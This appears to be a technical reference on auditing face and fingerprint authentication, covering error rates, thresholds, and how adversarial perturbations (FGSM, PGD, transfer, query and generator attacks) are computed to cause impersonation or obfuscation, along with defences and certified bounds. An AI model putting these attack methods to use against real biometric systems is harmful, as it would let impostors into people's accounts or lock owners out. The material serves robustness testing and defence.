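# Testing face and fingerprint authentication: imperceptible attacks and plausible inputs that cause failure

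## How face and fingerprint systems decide whom to accept

Face and fingerprint authentication systems, such as those in phones, door locks and bank apps, take a new image of a face or fingertip, compare it with one the person gave earlier, and accept the person if the two are similar enough. They don't require an exact match because two captures of the same finger are never identical. *Biometric authentication*, course notes from Rutgers University, contrasts the rule designers would like (accept if the scanned print equals the stored one) with the rule real systems follow (accept if the distance between the two is within a threshold).

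That rule can go wrong in very different ways. In one failure, an attacker trying to unlock a phone by face intercepts the image between the camera and the comparison software and shifts its pixels by small amounts that a computer has worked out. A person would notice no change and still see the attacker's face, yet the phone unlocks. In another, the owner's identical twin looks at the phone and it unlocks without anyone altering the image. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) reviews attacks that use such invisible pixel changes, and Apple's *About Face ID advanced technology* warns that a false match is more likely for twins and for siblings who look like the owner. The phone accepts the wrong person both times, but a test that would catch one failure can miss the other completely, and this reference explains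 why.

Both failures happen in verification, a one-to-one check. Someone claims an identity, sometimes just by picking up a phone, and the system compares their face or fingerprint with the data stored for that identity. Identification is a one-to-many search of a whole database for the person a face or fingerprint belongs to, and false matches become more likely as the database grows. ISO (2022), the international standards body, advises in its biometric vocabulary against using "authentication" as a synonym for either, but people commonly do, and here it means verification.

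### One attempt, step by step

The owner must first enrol. The system takes one or more captures, reduces them to a compact set of features and stores those as a template. It compares every later attempt with that template.

Each attempt starts with a sensor capturing the face or fingerprint. According to Apple's *Biometric security*, an iPhone's camera finds a face, checks that the eyes are open and directed at the device, then projects thousands of infrared dots and reads them to form a depth map, along with a flat infrared image. A fingerprint reader records the pattern of ridges on the fingertip. A bank that checks a new customer remotely usually has only a selfie taken on the customer's own phone or laptop.

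Software then judges whether the image is good enough to compare. *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), the rulebook of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that certifies authentication products, gives examples in which a person with a wet finger has to place it again and a person in a dark room has to find better light. When the system gets no usable image, testers record a failure to acquire. *Best Practices in Testing and Reporting Performance of Biometric Devices* (Mansfield and Wayman, 2002) notes that a stricter quality check can reduce both kinds of comparison error but leaves more attempts without a usable image.

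Some systems next run presentation attack detection (PAD), which is meant to distinguish a live face or finger from a fake one, such as a print, a replayed video or a mask. Apple trains an additional neural network for this. Depending on the design, PAD runs before the comparison or alongside it. ISO notes that PAD cannot infer anyone's intent. For example, a twin's face is live, so PAD has nothing fake to detect, whether the twin is stealing money or picked up the wrong phone.

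The next step, feature extraction, turns the image into something a computer can compare. Jain, Deb and Engelsma (2021), in *Biometrics*, say that features should differ widely between people and hardly at all between two captures of one person. For faces, the software first locates the face and aligns it. The simplest alignment method rotates and scales the picture until the eyes are in standard positions. A neural network then converts the aligned picture into an embedding, a list of typically a few hundred numbers. An individual number need not represent anything nameable, such as the width of the nose. Training adjusts the network to produce similar lists for pictures of the same person and dissimilar lists for pictures of different people.

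A common way to compare two embeddings *a* and *b* is cosine similarity:

similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (|a| × |b|)

Here |a| is the length of the arrow that list a represents, which is the square root of the sum of the list's squared entries. For example, the two-number lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) score 0. The score runs from −1 to 1 and depends only on the directions of the two arrows.

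At this stage the system compares only two lists of numbers, so any input whose list is close enough to the stored one will match. A twin's capture matches because the two faces are alike, while a computed perturbation makes dissimilar faces match by exploiting how the network turns pixels into numbers. This difference is a large part of why the two failures need separate tests. Photographing more people will turn up lookalikes, but it is very unlikely to turn up a calculated pattern of pixel changes.

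An older method of matching fingerprints uses no embedding. The software traces the ridges and marks the minutiae, mainly the points where a ridge ends or forks. A template can be little more than a list of these points, with the position of each and usually the direction of the ridge there. To compare two prints, the matcher finds the shift and rotation that best align the two sets of points, then bases the score on how many points agree. Because it compares the arrangement of points rather than the pixels, it can handle a finger placed crookedly or only partly on the sensor.

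Other fingerprint systems use learned features, which a neural network computes from the print much as it would from a face, or combine them with minutiae. Apple's Touch ID maps the angles at which the ridges flow and discards the minutiae data that someone would need to reconstruct the print. The choice of features affects testing because an attack that calculates pixel changes by working backwards through a neural network cannot be applied directly to a matcher that compares ridge endings.

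### Scores, thresholds and the two errors

The comparison yields a similarity score, and the system accepts if the score reaches the threshold. Some systems instead compute a distance, where a lower number means more alike, and accept if the distance is low enough. According to ISO, a confirmed claim shows that the threshold has been met but does not establish that the claim is true.

To measure how often a matcher decides wrongly, testers need comparisons whose correct answer they know independently of the matcher. A mated comparison pairs two captures of the same person or finger, and a non-mated comparison pairs captures of different people or fingers. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of non-mated comparisons that the matcher wrongly accepts at a given threshold. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of mated comparisons that it wrongly rejects at that threshold. Neither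 rate can be interpreted without its threshold, as the following example with ten invented scores shows.

| Comparison | Score | Threshold 0.40 | Threshold 0.55 | Threshold 0.70 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mated | 0.91 | accept | accept | accept |
| Mated | 0.84 | accept | accept | accept |
| Mated | 0.77 | accept | accept | accept |
| Mated | 0.66 | accept | accept | reject (error) |
| Non-mated | 0.61 | accept (error) | accept (error) | reject |
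| Mated | 0.52 | accept | reject (error) | reject (error) |
| Non-mated | 0.44 | accept (error) | reject | reject |
| Non-mated | 0.35 | reject | reject | reject |
| Non-mated | 0.22 | reject | reject | reject |
| Non-mated | 0.08 | reject | reject | reject |
| FMR | | 2 of 5 (40%) | 1 of 5 (20%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |
| FNMR | | 0 of 5 (0%) | 1 of 5 (20%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |

Raising the threshold from 0.40 to 0.70 removes both false matches but creates two false non-matches. No threshold removes all the errors, because one pair of strangers (0.61) scores higher than one pair of captures of the same person (0.52). Only a better sensor or better features could correct that order. Changing the threshold only trades one kind of error for the other, and a bank approving payments will probably want a higher threshold than someone who unlocks a phone many times a day.

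Both rates count only completed comparisons. A reader that refuses every dry or worn finger at the quality check, before any comparison, can therefore have a very low FNMR while locking out some of its owners.

The non-mated comparisons come from zero-effort attempts, which Mansfield and Wayman define as attempts in which a person presents their own face or finger just as they would against their own template. Nobody wears a mask or alters an image. ISO warns that these comparisons do not accurately model how a system behaves when it faces real impostors, and its standard for biometric performance testing (ISO, 2021) excludes people who deliberately try to subvert a system. Mansfield and Wayman also leave identical twins out of the FMR, so a buyer learns almost nothing about either of the failures on the phone from a low FMR calculated their way.

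### Whole transactions

A person at a locked phone gets more than one try. ISO defines a verification transaction as one or more attempts that end in a decision on the claim. Two more rates are calculated over transactions instead of comparisons. The false accept rate (FAR) is the share of transactions with a false claim that the system accepts, and the false reject rate (FRR) is the share with a true claim that it rejects. FAR can differ greatly from FMR, and FRR from FNMR, though the terms are easily confused.

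Mansfield and Wayman explain the difference with a system that allows three attempts. It falsely rejects its owner only if all three go wrong, in any mixture of failures to acquire and false non-matches. It falsely accepts a stranger if any one of the three produces an image that falsely matches. If *a* is the chance that an attempt yields no usable image, and if the three attempts are independent, then:

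FRR = (a + (1 − a) × FNMR)³

FAR = 1 − (1 − (1 − a) × FMR)³

With invented values of *a* = 5%, FNMR = 10% and FMR = 0.1%, a single attempt by the owner fails 14.5% of the time. Allowing three attempts lowers the FRR to about 0.3% but raises the FAR to about 0.28%, nearly three times the FMR.

Real attempts are not independent, though. A worn fingertip that failed once will probably fail again a second later, so its owner may be rejected almost every time by a system whose average FRR is tiny. Similarly, a stranger who scored low on the first try will mostly score low on the next two, so retries tend to raise the FAR by less than the formula predicts.

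Testers count failed captures differently. Mansfield and Wayman include failures to acquire in both the false acceptance rate (FAR) and the false rejection rate. FIDO Alliance counts a transaction as a false rejection if every attempt in it failed to produce a usable image, but it calculates FAR afterwards from stored transactions and leaves out capture failures. A login may involve more than one transaction. In an example from FIDO Alliance's rules, a device allows five transactions before it switches to another method such as a PIN. FIDO Alliance also notes that FAR "does not provide any information" on how a system behaves under a dedicated attack.

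### Where bad inputs enter

An input that makes the system err can get in at three places: at enrolment, at the sensor, or behind the sensor.

A poor template created at enrolment impairs every later comparison. Enrolment can also be abused, and ISO uses the term "fraudulent biometric enrolment data record" for a record that someone creates or changes to support wrongdoing. In remote identity checks, the enrolled image is the portrait on an identity document, which the system gets by photographing the document or reading its chip. Someone who controls that portrait can therefore choose the face that the selfie has to resemble. Some systems also keep updating the enrolled data after the first day. Apple's Face ID does this when it sees a close match and the correct passcode follows, which helps it adapt to changes such as a new beard but may also leave an opening for a lookalike who knows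 the passcode.

Most ordinary failures begin at the sensor, when it captures a twin's face, a face in a dim room or a worn fingertip. These are plausible failure inputs, meaning that they could come from an ordinary capture of a real person. Presentation attacks also enter at the sensor, because the attacker has to put a printed photo, a replayed video or a mask in front of the camera. Presentation attack detection (PAD) is designed to stop these fakes but can do little about plausible failure inputs.

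In an injection attack, an attacker bypasses the camera or fingerprint reader and feeds an image or video straight into the system. According to Rutgers University's notes, this can bypass checks for a live person unless the link from the sensor is authenticated and encrypted. Apple protects that link on its devices. Face ID's camera digitally signs its captures, takes the flat images and depth maps in a random order, and projects a dot pattern specific to the device. A built-in Touch ID sensor encrypts its scans for the Secure Enclave, the protected part of the chip that does the matching. The session key is based on a secret that the sensor and the Secure Enclave have shared since the factory. A bank that receives a selfie over the internet has a harder time protecting the link, because the camera belongs to the customer, who may be the attacker.

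An input built to match many people can be presented to the sensor as a moulded fingertip or inserted behind it as a file. An imperceptible perturbation, in its basic form, has to be inserted behind the camera. It consists of exact, tiny changes to pixel values, and printing the picture and photographing it again would blur or recolour many of them.

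## How imperceptible perturbations are computed and tested

An attacker who can inject an image behind the camera still has to work out which pixels to change and in which direction. Researchers treat this as an optimisation problem in which the goal is to move the similarity score as far as possible with a change too small for a person to notice. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) surveys such attacks on image-recognition systems in general. Face and fingerprint matchers need their own version of the attack because their networks output an embedding, and the attacker cares only about how close it is to another embedding.

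### Two goals and one budget

Deb, Mistry and Parthe (2023), in *AdvBiom*, a study of attacks on face and fingerprint matchers, distinguish impersonation from obfuscation. An impersonator wants to match someone else's enrolment. In obfuscation, the attacker wants a person's image not to match that person's own enrolment. If F is the network that computes embeddings, x the original image and δ the change to it, the two goals are:

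Impersonation: make cos(F(x + δ), F(t)) as large as possible

Obfuscation: make cos(F(x + δ), F(e)) as small as possible

Limit on both: |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

Here cos is the cosine similarity, t is a picture of the target, e is the person's own enrolled picture, and ε is the perturbation budget. A colour image has red, green and blue values from 0 to 255 for each pixel. A common budget is 8/255, which lets every value rise or fall by up to 8. The attacker only needs a δ that moves the score across the threshold, not the best possible one.

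Impersonation lets an attacker open someone else's phone. Obfuscation makes the rightful owner's login fail, which can be the attacker's aim. Deb and colleagues give the example of an attacker who alters enrolled images so that citizens can no longer prove their identity and collect government benefits. Obfuscation is generally easier because the altered image only has to move away from one embedding, in any direction, whereas an impersonator's image has to end up near a particular one.

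The per-pixel limit is one of several ways to approximate what people notice. Some attacks instead limit the L2 norm of the change, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. This allows a few pixels to change a lot if the rest barely change. Testers often also report structural similarity, a score that compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images and equals 1 when they are identical.

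### Why tiny changes are enough

Changing pixel values by up to eight steps out of 255 is enough to make a face recognition system mistake one person for another, because the attacker can change every value at once. *Adaptive Adversarial Augmentation for Controllable Face Synthesis* (2026), like much work on face recognition, resizes faces to 112 × 112 pixels, which gives 112 × 112 × 3 = 37,632 values per image.

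Suppose, as a simplification, that the score is linear: the system multiplies each value by a weight and adds up the results. Let every weight be 0.001 or −0.001, and let pixel values run from 0 to 1, so that the budget is 8/255 ≈ 0.031. An attacker who knows the weights raises each value that has a positive weight and lowers each value that has a negative one. All 37,632 contributions then push the same way:

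37,632 × 0.001 × 8/255 ≈ 1.18

If the attacker instead picks the direction for each value by tossing a coin, most contributions cancel. The typical shift grows only with the square root of the number of values:

√37,632 × 0.001 × 8/255 ≈ 0.006

Both changes are the same size at every pixel and look like faint grain, but the aligned one moves the score 194 times as far. In the main experiments of *AdvBiom*, ArcFace, a widely used open face matcher, accepts a match at a cosine similarity of 0.28 or higher. The figure of 1.18 does not predict what a real network would do, because a real network isn't linear and a cosine cannot exceed 1. But for small changes around one image, a network behaves roughly like a linear score whose weights are the network's gradient at that image.

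*Envisage* (2026), a paper on previewing the results of nose surgery, added random noise to part of the face in 51 pictures and measured how far ArcFace's embedding moved. The median shift was about 6 millionths per unit of L2 length, with pixel values between 0 and 255. *Envisage* derives an upper bound on how far an edit can shift the similarity from a higher percentile of these measurements. That inference fails for deliberate attacks, because random noise almost never points in the direction an attacker would choose. For the same reason, a vendor who adds noise to test images and sees no errors has learned very little about the effect of computed perturbations.

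### Following the gradient

The gradient of the score lists, for each pixel value, how fast the score would change if that value rose slightly. A tester who has the network's internals can compute the whole gradient in one backward pass, the same calculation that training uses.

The one-step attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It ignores how large each entry of the gradient is and uses only the sign. For impersonation:

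altered image = x + ε × sign(gradient of the score)

Every value moves by the full budget, up or down. For obfuscation the plus becomes a minus.

The iterated attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

1. Start from x, or from x plus a small random change.
2. Compute the gradient at the current image.
3. Move every value by a small step α in the direction that helps.
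4. Pull back any value that has strayed more than ε from the original or left the valid range, and return to step 2.

With a budget of 8 and a step of 2, a pixel value of 100 might go to 102, 104, 106 and 108 and then stay there, because 110 would exceed the budget. It might also start decreasing partway through if the gradient changes sign. Being able to change direction is the advantage over a single step, because the linear approximation holds only near the current image, so a direction that helped at the start can hurt later.

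Both methods came from image classification, where a network assigns each image to one of a fixed list of categories and the attacker lowers the probability of the right one. A face matcher in use has no such list because new people enrol all the time, so Deb and colleagues replaced the classification loss with one minus the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the original and altered images. Before any change, the two images are identical and their similarity is at its maximum of 1, where the gradient is zero and gives the first step no direction. Starting from a random perturbation avoids this problem, as does comparing the altered image with a different enrolled photo.

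In one example, FGSM reduced ArcFace's similarity score between a photo of Tiger Woods and its altered copy to 0.27, and PGD reduced it to 0.12. Both scores were below the 0.36 threshold given with the pictures. The PGD change was easier to see.

### When the matcher is hidden

These calculations require access to the model's internals, called white-box access. A tester with black-box access sees only the model's outputs, and an outside attacker may not get much more than that from a bank or a phone maker. How realistic the white-box case is remains in dispute. Testers who can't compute the gradient directly have three main alternatives.

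The simplest method is transfer, in which the attacker computes the change on a substitute matcher and hopes that it also works on the target. This can succeed because different networks learn related features. Deb and colleagues fed 1,456 images of ten people to ArcFace and to an older matcher, FaceNet, and found that the correlations among ArcFace's embeddings had a similar pattern to those among FaceNet's.

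How well a change transfers from one model to another depends on the pair. Rosberg, Englund and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks and Identity Leakage in De-Identification Systems*, attacked software that uses ArcFace to help replace faces with invented ones. They counted how often six matchers could still recognise the original person, which is a less direct measure than breaking into a login. With thresholds set for a false match rate (FMR) of 0.1%, the average recognition rate was 20.1% when they computed the attack on ArcFace. It was 8.5% with CosFace, which also learns embeddings compared by angle, and 1.7% with FaceNet, which learns embeddings compared by straight-line distance. It was 1.8% with a network trained only on photos of everyday objects, and 0.2% without an attack. The averages include visible effects such as artificial fog and snow, so they are better evidence of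 which models resemble each other than of how well invisible changes work.

An attacker can optimise against several substitute models at once, because an image that fools all of them is more likely to fool the target too. *Adv-TGD* (2026), which alters faces with an image generator, uses three substitutes for each hidden target.

A query-based attack needs no substitute model. The attacker submits a slightly changed image, reads the similarity score, keeps the change if the score moved the right way, and tries again. Measuring the gradient one pixel value at a time would take 37,632 queries for a single step on a small face image, so practical methods change many pixels together. In *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) built a grey pattern from soft blobs, using about 10,000 queries to ArcFace. Their pattern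 is a visible patch on the forehead, but it gives an idea of how many queries the method needs. A login that reveals only yes or no and locks after a few failures would prevent this search, but an attacker could run it on their own copy of the matcher or on a service that returns scores without limit.

In a generator-based attack, the attacker trains a second network to produce the changes. Training requires the gradients of one matcher, but the trained generator can then alter any new face in a single pass, without querying the matcher or having any other access to it. Researchers call this semi-white-box access.

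### What the attacks achieved on faces

Deb, Zhang and Jain (2019) trained the best-known generator of this kind, *AdvFaces*, against FaceNet on 494,414 images of 10,575 people. Training penalized the generator when the altered image had the wrong similarity score, when the L2 norm of the change exceeded a set size, and when a separate network could tell the altered image from a real photo. The similarity penalty had ten times the weight of the L2 penalty.

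They then tested on 9,614 images of 1,680 other people, using FaceNet and four matchers that were not used in training, two of them commercial. They set each matcher's threshold to give an FMR of 0.1% (which they call FAR). *AdvBiom* reprints the same face results, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Matcher | Obfuscation, AdvFaces | Obfuscation, PGD | Impersonation, AdvFaces | Impersonation, PGD |
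| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FaceNet (used in training) | 99.7 | 99.7 | 20.9 | 76.8 |
| SphereFace | 97.2 | 99.3 | 20.2 | 9.0 |
| ArcFace | 64.5 | 33.3 | 24.3 | 19.5 |
| Commercial matcher A | 83.0 | 18.7 | 20.8 | 1.8 |
| Commercial matcher B | 60.7 | 1.5 | 19.9 | 12.5 |
| Structural similarity to the original | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.92 | 0.77 |

PGD's structural similarity of 0.29 in the obfuscation test (bottom row) means that it badly damaged the pictures, so its 99.7% success rate on FaceNet is no evidence about imperceptible changes. Even with that damage, PGD did worse than AdvFaces on both commercial matchers. In the impersonation test, about one in five faces altered by AdvFaces matched the target on each system, whereas unaltered strangers would match about once in a thousand. FaceNet is weaker than that result suggests, since PGD reached 76.8% on it with somewhat more visible changes.

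AdvFaces also sets no limit on how much each pixel can change. Its changes are concentrated around the eyebrows, eyes and nose, and *AdvBiom* maps them by marking pixels that changed by more than 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. A limit of 8/255 would allow a change of about 0.03. The images may still look natural, but these success rates are not directly comparable with those from a test at 8/255.

More recent papers report the budget, and their results differ widely. In *FDeID-Toolbox*, Wei, Yu and Zhao (2026) tested obfuscation attacks as privacy protection, with a budget of 8/255, a step of 2/255 and 20 steps. At an FMR of 0.1%, ArcFace accepted 98.4% of the original faces and still accepted 91.9% of those altered with PGD. AdaFace, a newer matcher, accepted 98.0% of the PGD-altered faces. Even after TIP-IM, their strongest pixel attack, ArcFace accepted 79.1% and AdaFace 93.3%.

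Wei and colleagues attribute the low success to poor transfer, since they computed the changes on ArcFace. That explains the low success on AdaFace but not on ArcFace, unless they used a different version of ArcFace to compute the changes. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (2025) reports that white-box PGD succeeded 26.4% of the time at the smallest noise limit tested and 99.8% at the largest, with much lower rates on other matchers. The small effect on ArcFace may therefore be due to a weak attack rather than a robust matcher. The transfer results are easier to believe, because in several studies changes computed on one matcher were much less effective on another.

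### Fingerprints

There is far less evidence for fingerprints, and it differs between learned matchers, minutiae matchers and the networks that do presentation attack detection (PAD).

The gradient methods apply unchanged to learned matchers. In *AdvBiom*, Deb and colleagues attacked the learned matcher DeepPrint with white-box access, then tested the same altered prints on two commercial matchers, VeriFinger and Innovatrics. The table gives the percentage of 2,000 mated pairs that each system still accepted at an FMR of 0.01%. DeepFool is another gradient method, and the last column shows the paper's own attack.

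| Matcher | Unaltered | FGSM | DeepFool | PGD | AdvBiom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepPrint | 94.6 | 36.2 | 30.4 | 68.8 | 46.4 |
| VeriFinger | 99.1 | 95.2 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 56.3 |
| Innovatrics | 97.0 | 93.0 | 92.7 | 94.8 | 41.4 |

Under DeepFool, the share of genuine prints that DeepPrint rejected rose from about one in twenty to more than two in three. Deb and colleagues attribute this to DeepPrint's reliance on the texture of the print, which pixel noise disturbs. The result is for a single learned matcher. The experiment covers only obfuscation, so it does not show how often a computed change would make the matcher accept a stranger's finger, which is the more worrying failure for authentication.

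Pixel changes computed on DeepPrint had little effect on the commercial matchers. These matchers are proprietary, but moving minutiae affects them strongly, which suggests that they compare minutiae. Faint noise rarely creates or removes a ridge ending, which may explain the small effect. However, the experiment included no pixel changes designed for these matchers, so the table can't rule out that a query-based attack, or one that computes gradients through a neural network for finding minutiae, might work better.

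AdvBiom did work against minutiae matchers, but it alters the fingerprint visibly. It shifts each minutia by a total of 20 pixels, horizontal and vertical movement combined, and then warps the ridges around 16 control points. The result still looks like a fingerprint, but a careful comparison with the original would show that the ridges had moved. The attack therefore doesn't fill the gap in the evidence on whether imperceptible changes can fool these matchers. It also didn't help impostors, since VeriFinger's average score for non-mated pairs changed by only 0.53 points, on a scale where a match needs 48.

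The evidence is most limited for PAD networks. *AdvBiom* tested only matchers, and few perturbation tests of fingerprint PAD have been published, so an auditor who needs a success rate for a particular product will have to measure it. The attack is simple in principle, because the network outputs a score for how live the finger looks and an attacker could follow its gradient upwards. To log in, the attacker would also have to keep the print matching, so the change has to work against both the PAD network and the matcher.

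### What a sound audit has to state

*A Test Suite for Efficient Robustness Evaluation of Face Recognition Systems* (Zhang and Sun, 2025) defines robustness as the probability that, for a random pair of images, no altered version within the perturbation budget changes the system's decision. An attack shows that a pair is not robust by finding an altered version that does change the decision. If the attack finds none, either none exists or the search missed it. A perturbation test can therefore overestimate robustness, but it cannot underestimate it unless the test was set up incorrectly.

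The result also holds only for the kind of change tested. Zhang and Sun point out that weakness to one kind need not imply weakness to another, and they want a separate figure for each kind and each size limit. An audit report should state what access the tester had, how the tester measured the size of a change, what the limit was, and what scale the pixel values were on. *AdvBiom* converts pixel values to a range of about −1 to 1 before they reach the network, and 8 steps on that scale come to 0.063. A tester who enters 0.031, the value for a 0 to 1 scale, unintentionally halves the limit. Image files normally store whole numbers, and rounding can undo part of a very small change, so the tester should save the altered picture and score the saved file.

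Success rates should be measured at a fixed FMR, with the threshold set from unaltered, non-mated comparisons on the same matcher. In the study by Rosberg and colleagues, tightening the FMR from 0.1% to 0.001% cut the average success rate of the ArcFace attack from 20.1% to 7.3%. *AdvBiom* includes a sample face, made by warping the picture, that scores 0.33 on ArcFace. The attack succeeds at the threshold of 0.36 given next to the picture but fails at the 0.28 used in the paper's main experiments.

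A no-attack baseline is just as necessary. In *Adv-TGD*, which measures impersonation, unaltered images counted as successful impersonations 4.3% of the time on average, and 13.6% of the time for one matcher on one dataset. An attack with a 15% success rate there would have added only 1.4 percentage points. For obfuscation, the baseline is the false non-match rate (FNMR) on unaltered images.

### Catching weak attacks

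White-box success should approach 100% as the perturbation budget grows, because with no limit an impersonator could replace the image with a photo of the target. If success levels off well below 100%, the problem is in the attack rather than the matcher. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* passes this check.

An iterated attack should also do at least as well as a single step with the same budget. In the fingerprint results it did worse, as DeepPrint accepted 36.2% of prints after one step of FGSM but 68.8% after PGD. Unless the budgets differed, PGD was badly tuned, and DeepPrint is weaker than it appears under PGD. Perturbations computed on another model are also suspicious when they beat white-box ones, because this usually means that the target's gradients are misleading. Rerunning the white-box attack with more steps and several random starts is an easy way to check for these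 problems.

### Attacks that know the defence

Many systems under test will have some defence against perturbations, and the tester has to account for it in the attack. The main defence is adversarial training. At each training step, the developer computes altered images against the current network, then adjusts the network to give them the right embeddings. This is slow because the attack has to run at every step. Kilany and Mahfouz add that such training protects against particular attacks but leaves the network open to others.

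Rosberg and colleagues use a variant in which a copy of ArcFace learns to give an altered image the embedding that the original network gives the clean one. This helped against distortions such as snow and fog. For fine pixel noise, they suggest a low-pass filter, which smooths away rapid changes between neighbouring pixels. But they computed their attacks on the face encoders alone. An attacker who knows about the filter can include it in the gradient calculation and look for smoother changes that survive it, so the filter's success is provisional until someone tests it against such an attack.

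*StyleAT* (Shapira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) tested defences against two attacks that use image generators to alter things like age or pose. One of these, DiffPrivate, was much less successful after the pictures were compressed as JPEGs. Compression mostly removes fine noise, so the paper concludes that DiffPrivate had relied partly on imperceptible pixel changes. DiffPure, a defence that adds noise to an image and then reconstructs it, also worked against DiffPrivate, and an auditor who had tried only that attack would have recommended it. However, DiffPure was counterproductive against the paper's own attack, BoundStyle.

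Shapira and colleagues consider attackers who know the model and the defence, only the undefended model, or neither. They focus on the first case, which is the right one for an audit because a defence that depends on secrecy may fail as soon as someone studies the product. Their adversarial training, which mixes clean images, generator edits and small pixel changes, raised the share of genuine faces recognised under BoundStyle by up to 28.6%, compared with at most 6.0% for the defences not designed for such edits. This kind of retraining also shifts the scores of ordinary comparisons, so the tester has to set the threshold again before measuring anything.

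Outside testers often can't get access to a system's internals. Zhang and Sun offer a set of altered face images for them, chosen so that results on the set agree with those of full attacks and formal measures. The tester only has to run the system on these images, which Zhang and Sun found to be more than 200 times faster than existing approaches. A secret random seed can vary the set, so that a developer can't train on the exact test images. However, the images rely on transfer because they aren't fitted to the product under test. Doing well on them should therefore count for less than surviving an attack built for that system, though a bad result is still informative.

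### What certified bounds guarantee

The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) notes that adversarial training comes with no formal guarantee. Certification provides one by proving that no change below a given size can alter the decision.

One route is to limit how fast the embedding can change. A network is K-Lipschitz if moving the input by some distance never moves the output by more than K times that distance. Suppose this holds for embeddings scaled to length 1, and the enrolled template stays fixed. Then the cosine score also moves by at most K times the L2 length of the change, and the decision is safe as long as:

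L2 length of the change < |score − threshold| / K

If an impostor scores 0.10 against a threshold of 0.28 and the network has K = 1, no change to the image shorter than 0.18 can produce a match. Spread evenly over the image's 37,632 values, a change of that length alters each value by about a quarter of 1/255. Changing every value by 8/255 gives a length of about 6.1. To rule out a match for all changes of up to 8/255 per value, K would have to be about 0.03, and a network with so small a K would probably struggle to tell people apart.

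Paik, Kim and colleagues, in *Towards Certifiably Robust Face Recognition*, derived such guarantees for face verification. Most earlier work dealt with classifiers, which have fixed categories, whereas a verification system must handle people who were not in its training data. They proved that K = 1 is sufficient for a guarantee, but found that training typical face systems to meet this condition gives a very small certified size, so they proposed a different training method to increase it. Zhang and Sun note that computing K exactly for an existing network is intractable in general, even with two layers, and that approximating it around a single image can take minutes.

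Randomised smoothing avoids that calculation. The system adds random noise to many copies of the image and averages the results. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) explains that the averaged output, after a rescaling, is Lipschitz with a constant of 1/σ, where σ is the strength of the noise, whatever the original network was like. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) carries the idea over to embeddings. For any change of L2 length up to ε, the cosine similarity between the clean and the altered embedding is at least:

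2Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − ε/σ) − 1

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. S measures how well the embedding withstands random noise, on a scale where 1 means noise has no effect. If, for illustration, S = 0.95 and ε = σ, the guaranteed similarity is about 0.48.

A guaranteed cosine of 0.48 is of little use in a login because it allows the embedding to turn by up to 61 degrees. A threshold of 0.28 accepts anything within 74 degrees of the template, so the guarantee rules out a false rejection only if the owner's clean image lies within about 13 degrees of the template, a similarity of roughly 0.98. A stranger's embedding typically lies near 90 degrees from the template, so a turn of only 16 degrees would be enough for a false match, which the certificate can't exclude. An auditor who receives a certificate should therefore ask for the share of mated and non-mated comparisons whose decisions it protects,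 at the product's own threshold and for a stated size of change.

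## What a perturbation test measures and what it misses

A certificate, like a failed attack, covers only small changes to pictures the tester already had. Someone buying a matcher also wants to know how often it will reject owners and whether some ordinary situation makes it unreliable. A matcher can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

### Three error rates

Let C(x) be the system's decision on an image x, and y the correct decision. The three error rates are:

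Perturbation error: the share of test images xᵢ for which some change δ within the budget makes C(xᵢ + δ) ≠ yᵢ

Average error: the sum of p(c) × e(c) over all conditions c

Highest error: the largest e(c) among the plausible conditions c

A condition c is something like dim light or a wet finger. The error rate in that condition is e(c), and the share of real attempts that happen in it is p(c).

These rates rest on different assumptions about who chooses the input. The perturbation error assumes an attacker who controls every pixel value and finds the worst possible change within the budget, but who must start from an image in the test set. The average error assumes that nobody is trying to cause a mistake, and that dim rooms and wet fingers occur as often as they do in real life. The highest error assumes that a person or a circumstance fixes the condition and that the input otherwise varies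 by chance. For example, an impostor might wait until dark, while a nurse on night shifts always unlocks her phone in a dim ward, so the average over all users is a poor guide to her experience.

*RobFR* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of attacks on face matchers, estimates the perturbation error by attacking each pair of images and counting the pairs that the matcher then gets wrong. The count includes pairs it got wrong before the attack, so with a perturbation budget of zero the result is the ordinary error on the test set. The benchmark also searches for the smallest budget that makes the matcher get each pair wrong, and plots attack success against budget. This curve is more informative than a single error rate because no single budget marks the limit of what people notice.

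To calculate the average error rate correctly, the tester has to know how often each condition occurs. A trial in a bright office sets p(dim light) to zero, perhaps unintentionally. The highest error rate for any condition depends on how finely the tester divides the conditions. Splitting "dim light" into "dim light with glasses" and "dim light without glasses" can raise the highest rate but never lower it. If every capture counted as its own condition, the highest rate would be 100% for any matcher that made even one error. The tester therefore has to choose the conditions, and a minimum number of attempts for each, before seeing any results.

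### Two invented matchers

Suppose 5% of genuine attempts happen in dim light, and a buyer must choose between two matchers. All the figures below are for false rejections, so the perturbation test here is an obfuscation attack.

| | Matcher A | Matcher B | Better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Error in normal light | 1% | 2% | A |
| Error in dim light | 40% | 6% | B |
| Average error | 2.95% | 2.2% | B |
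| Highest error | 40% | 6% | B |
| Perturbation error | 35% | 95% | A |

The averages come from weighting each condition by how often it occurs:

A: 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 40% = 2.95%

B: 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 6% = 2.2%

A tester would recommend A after running only the perturbation test, but B after measuring either of the other two rates. A would reject the nurse on night shifts four times in ten.

The ranking of A and B can also depend on whether we compare average or highest error. A has the lower average if dim light accounts for less than one attempt in 35, or about 2.9%. If it accounts for 2% of attempts, for example, A's average error is 1.78% and B's is 2.08%, although A still fails 40% of the time in dim light.

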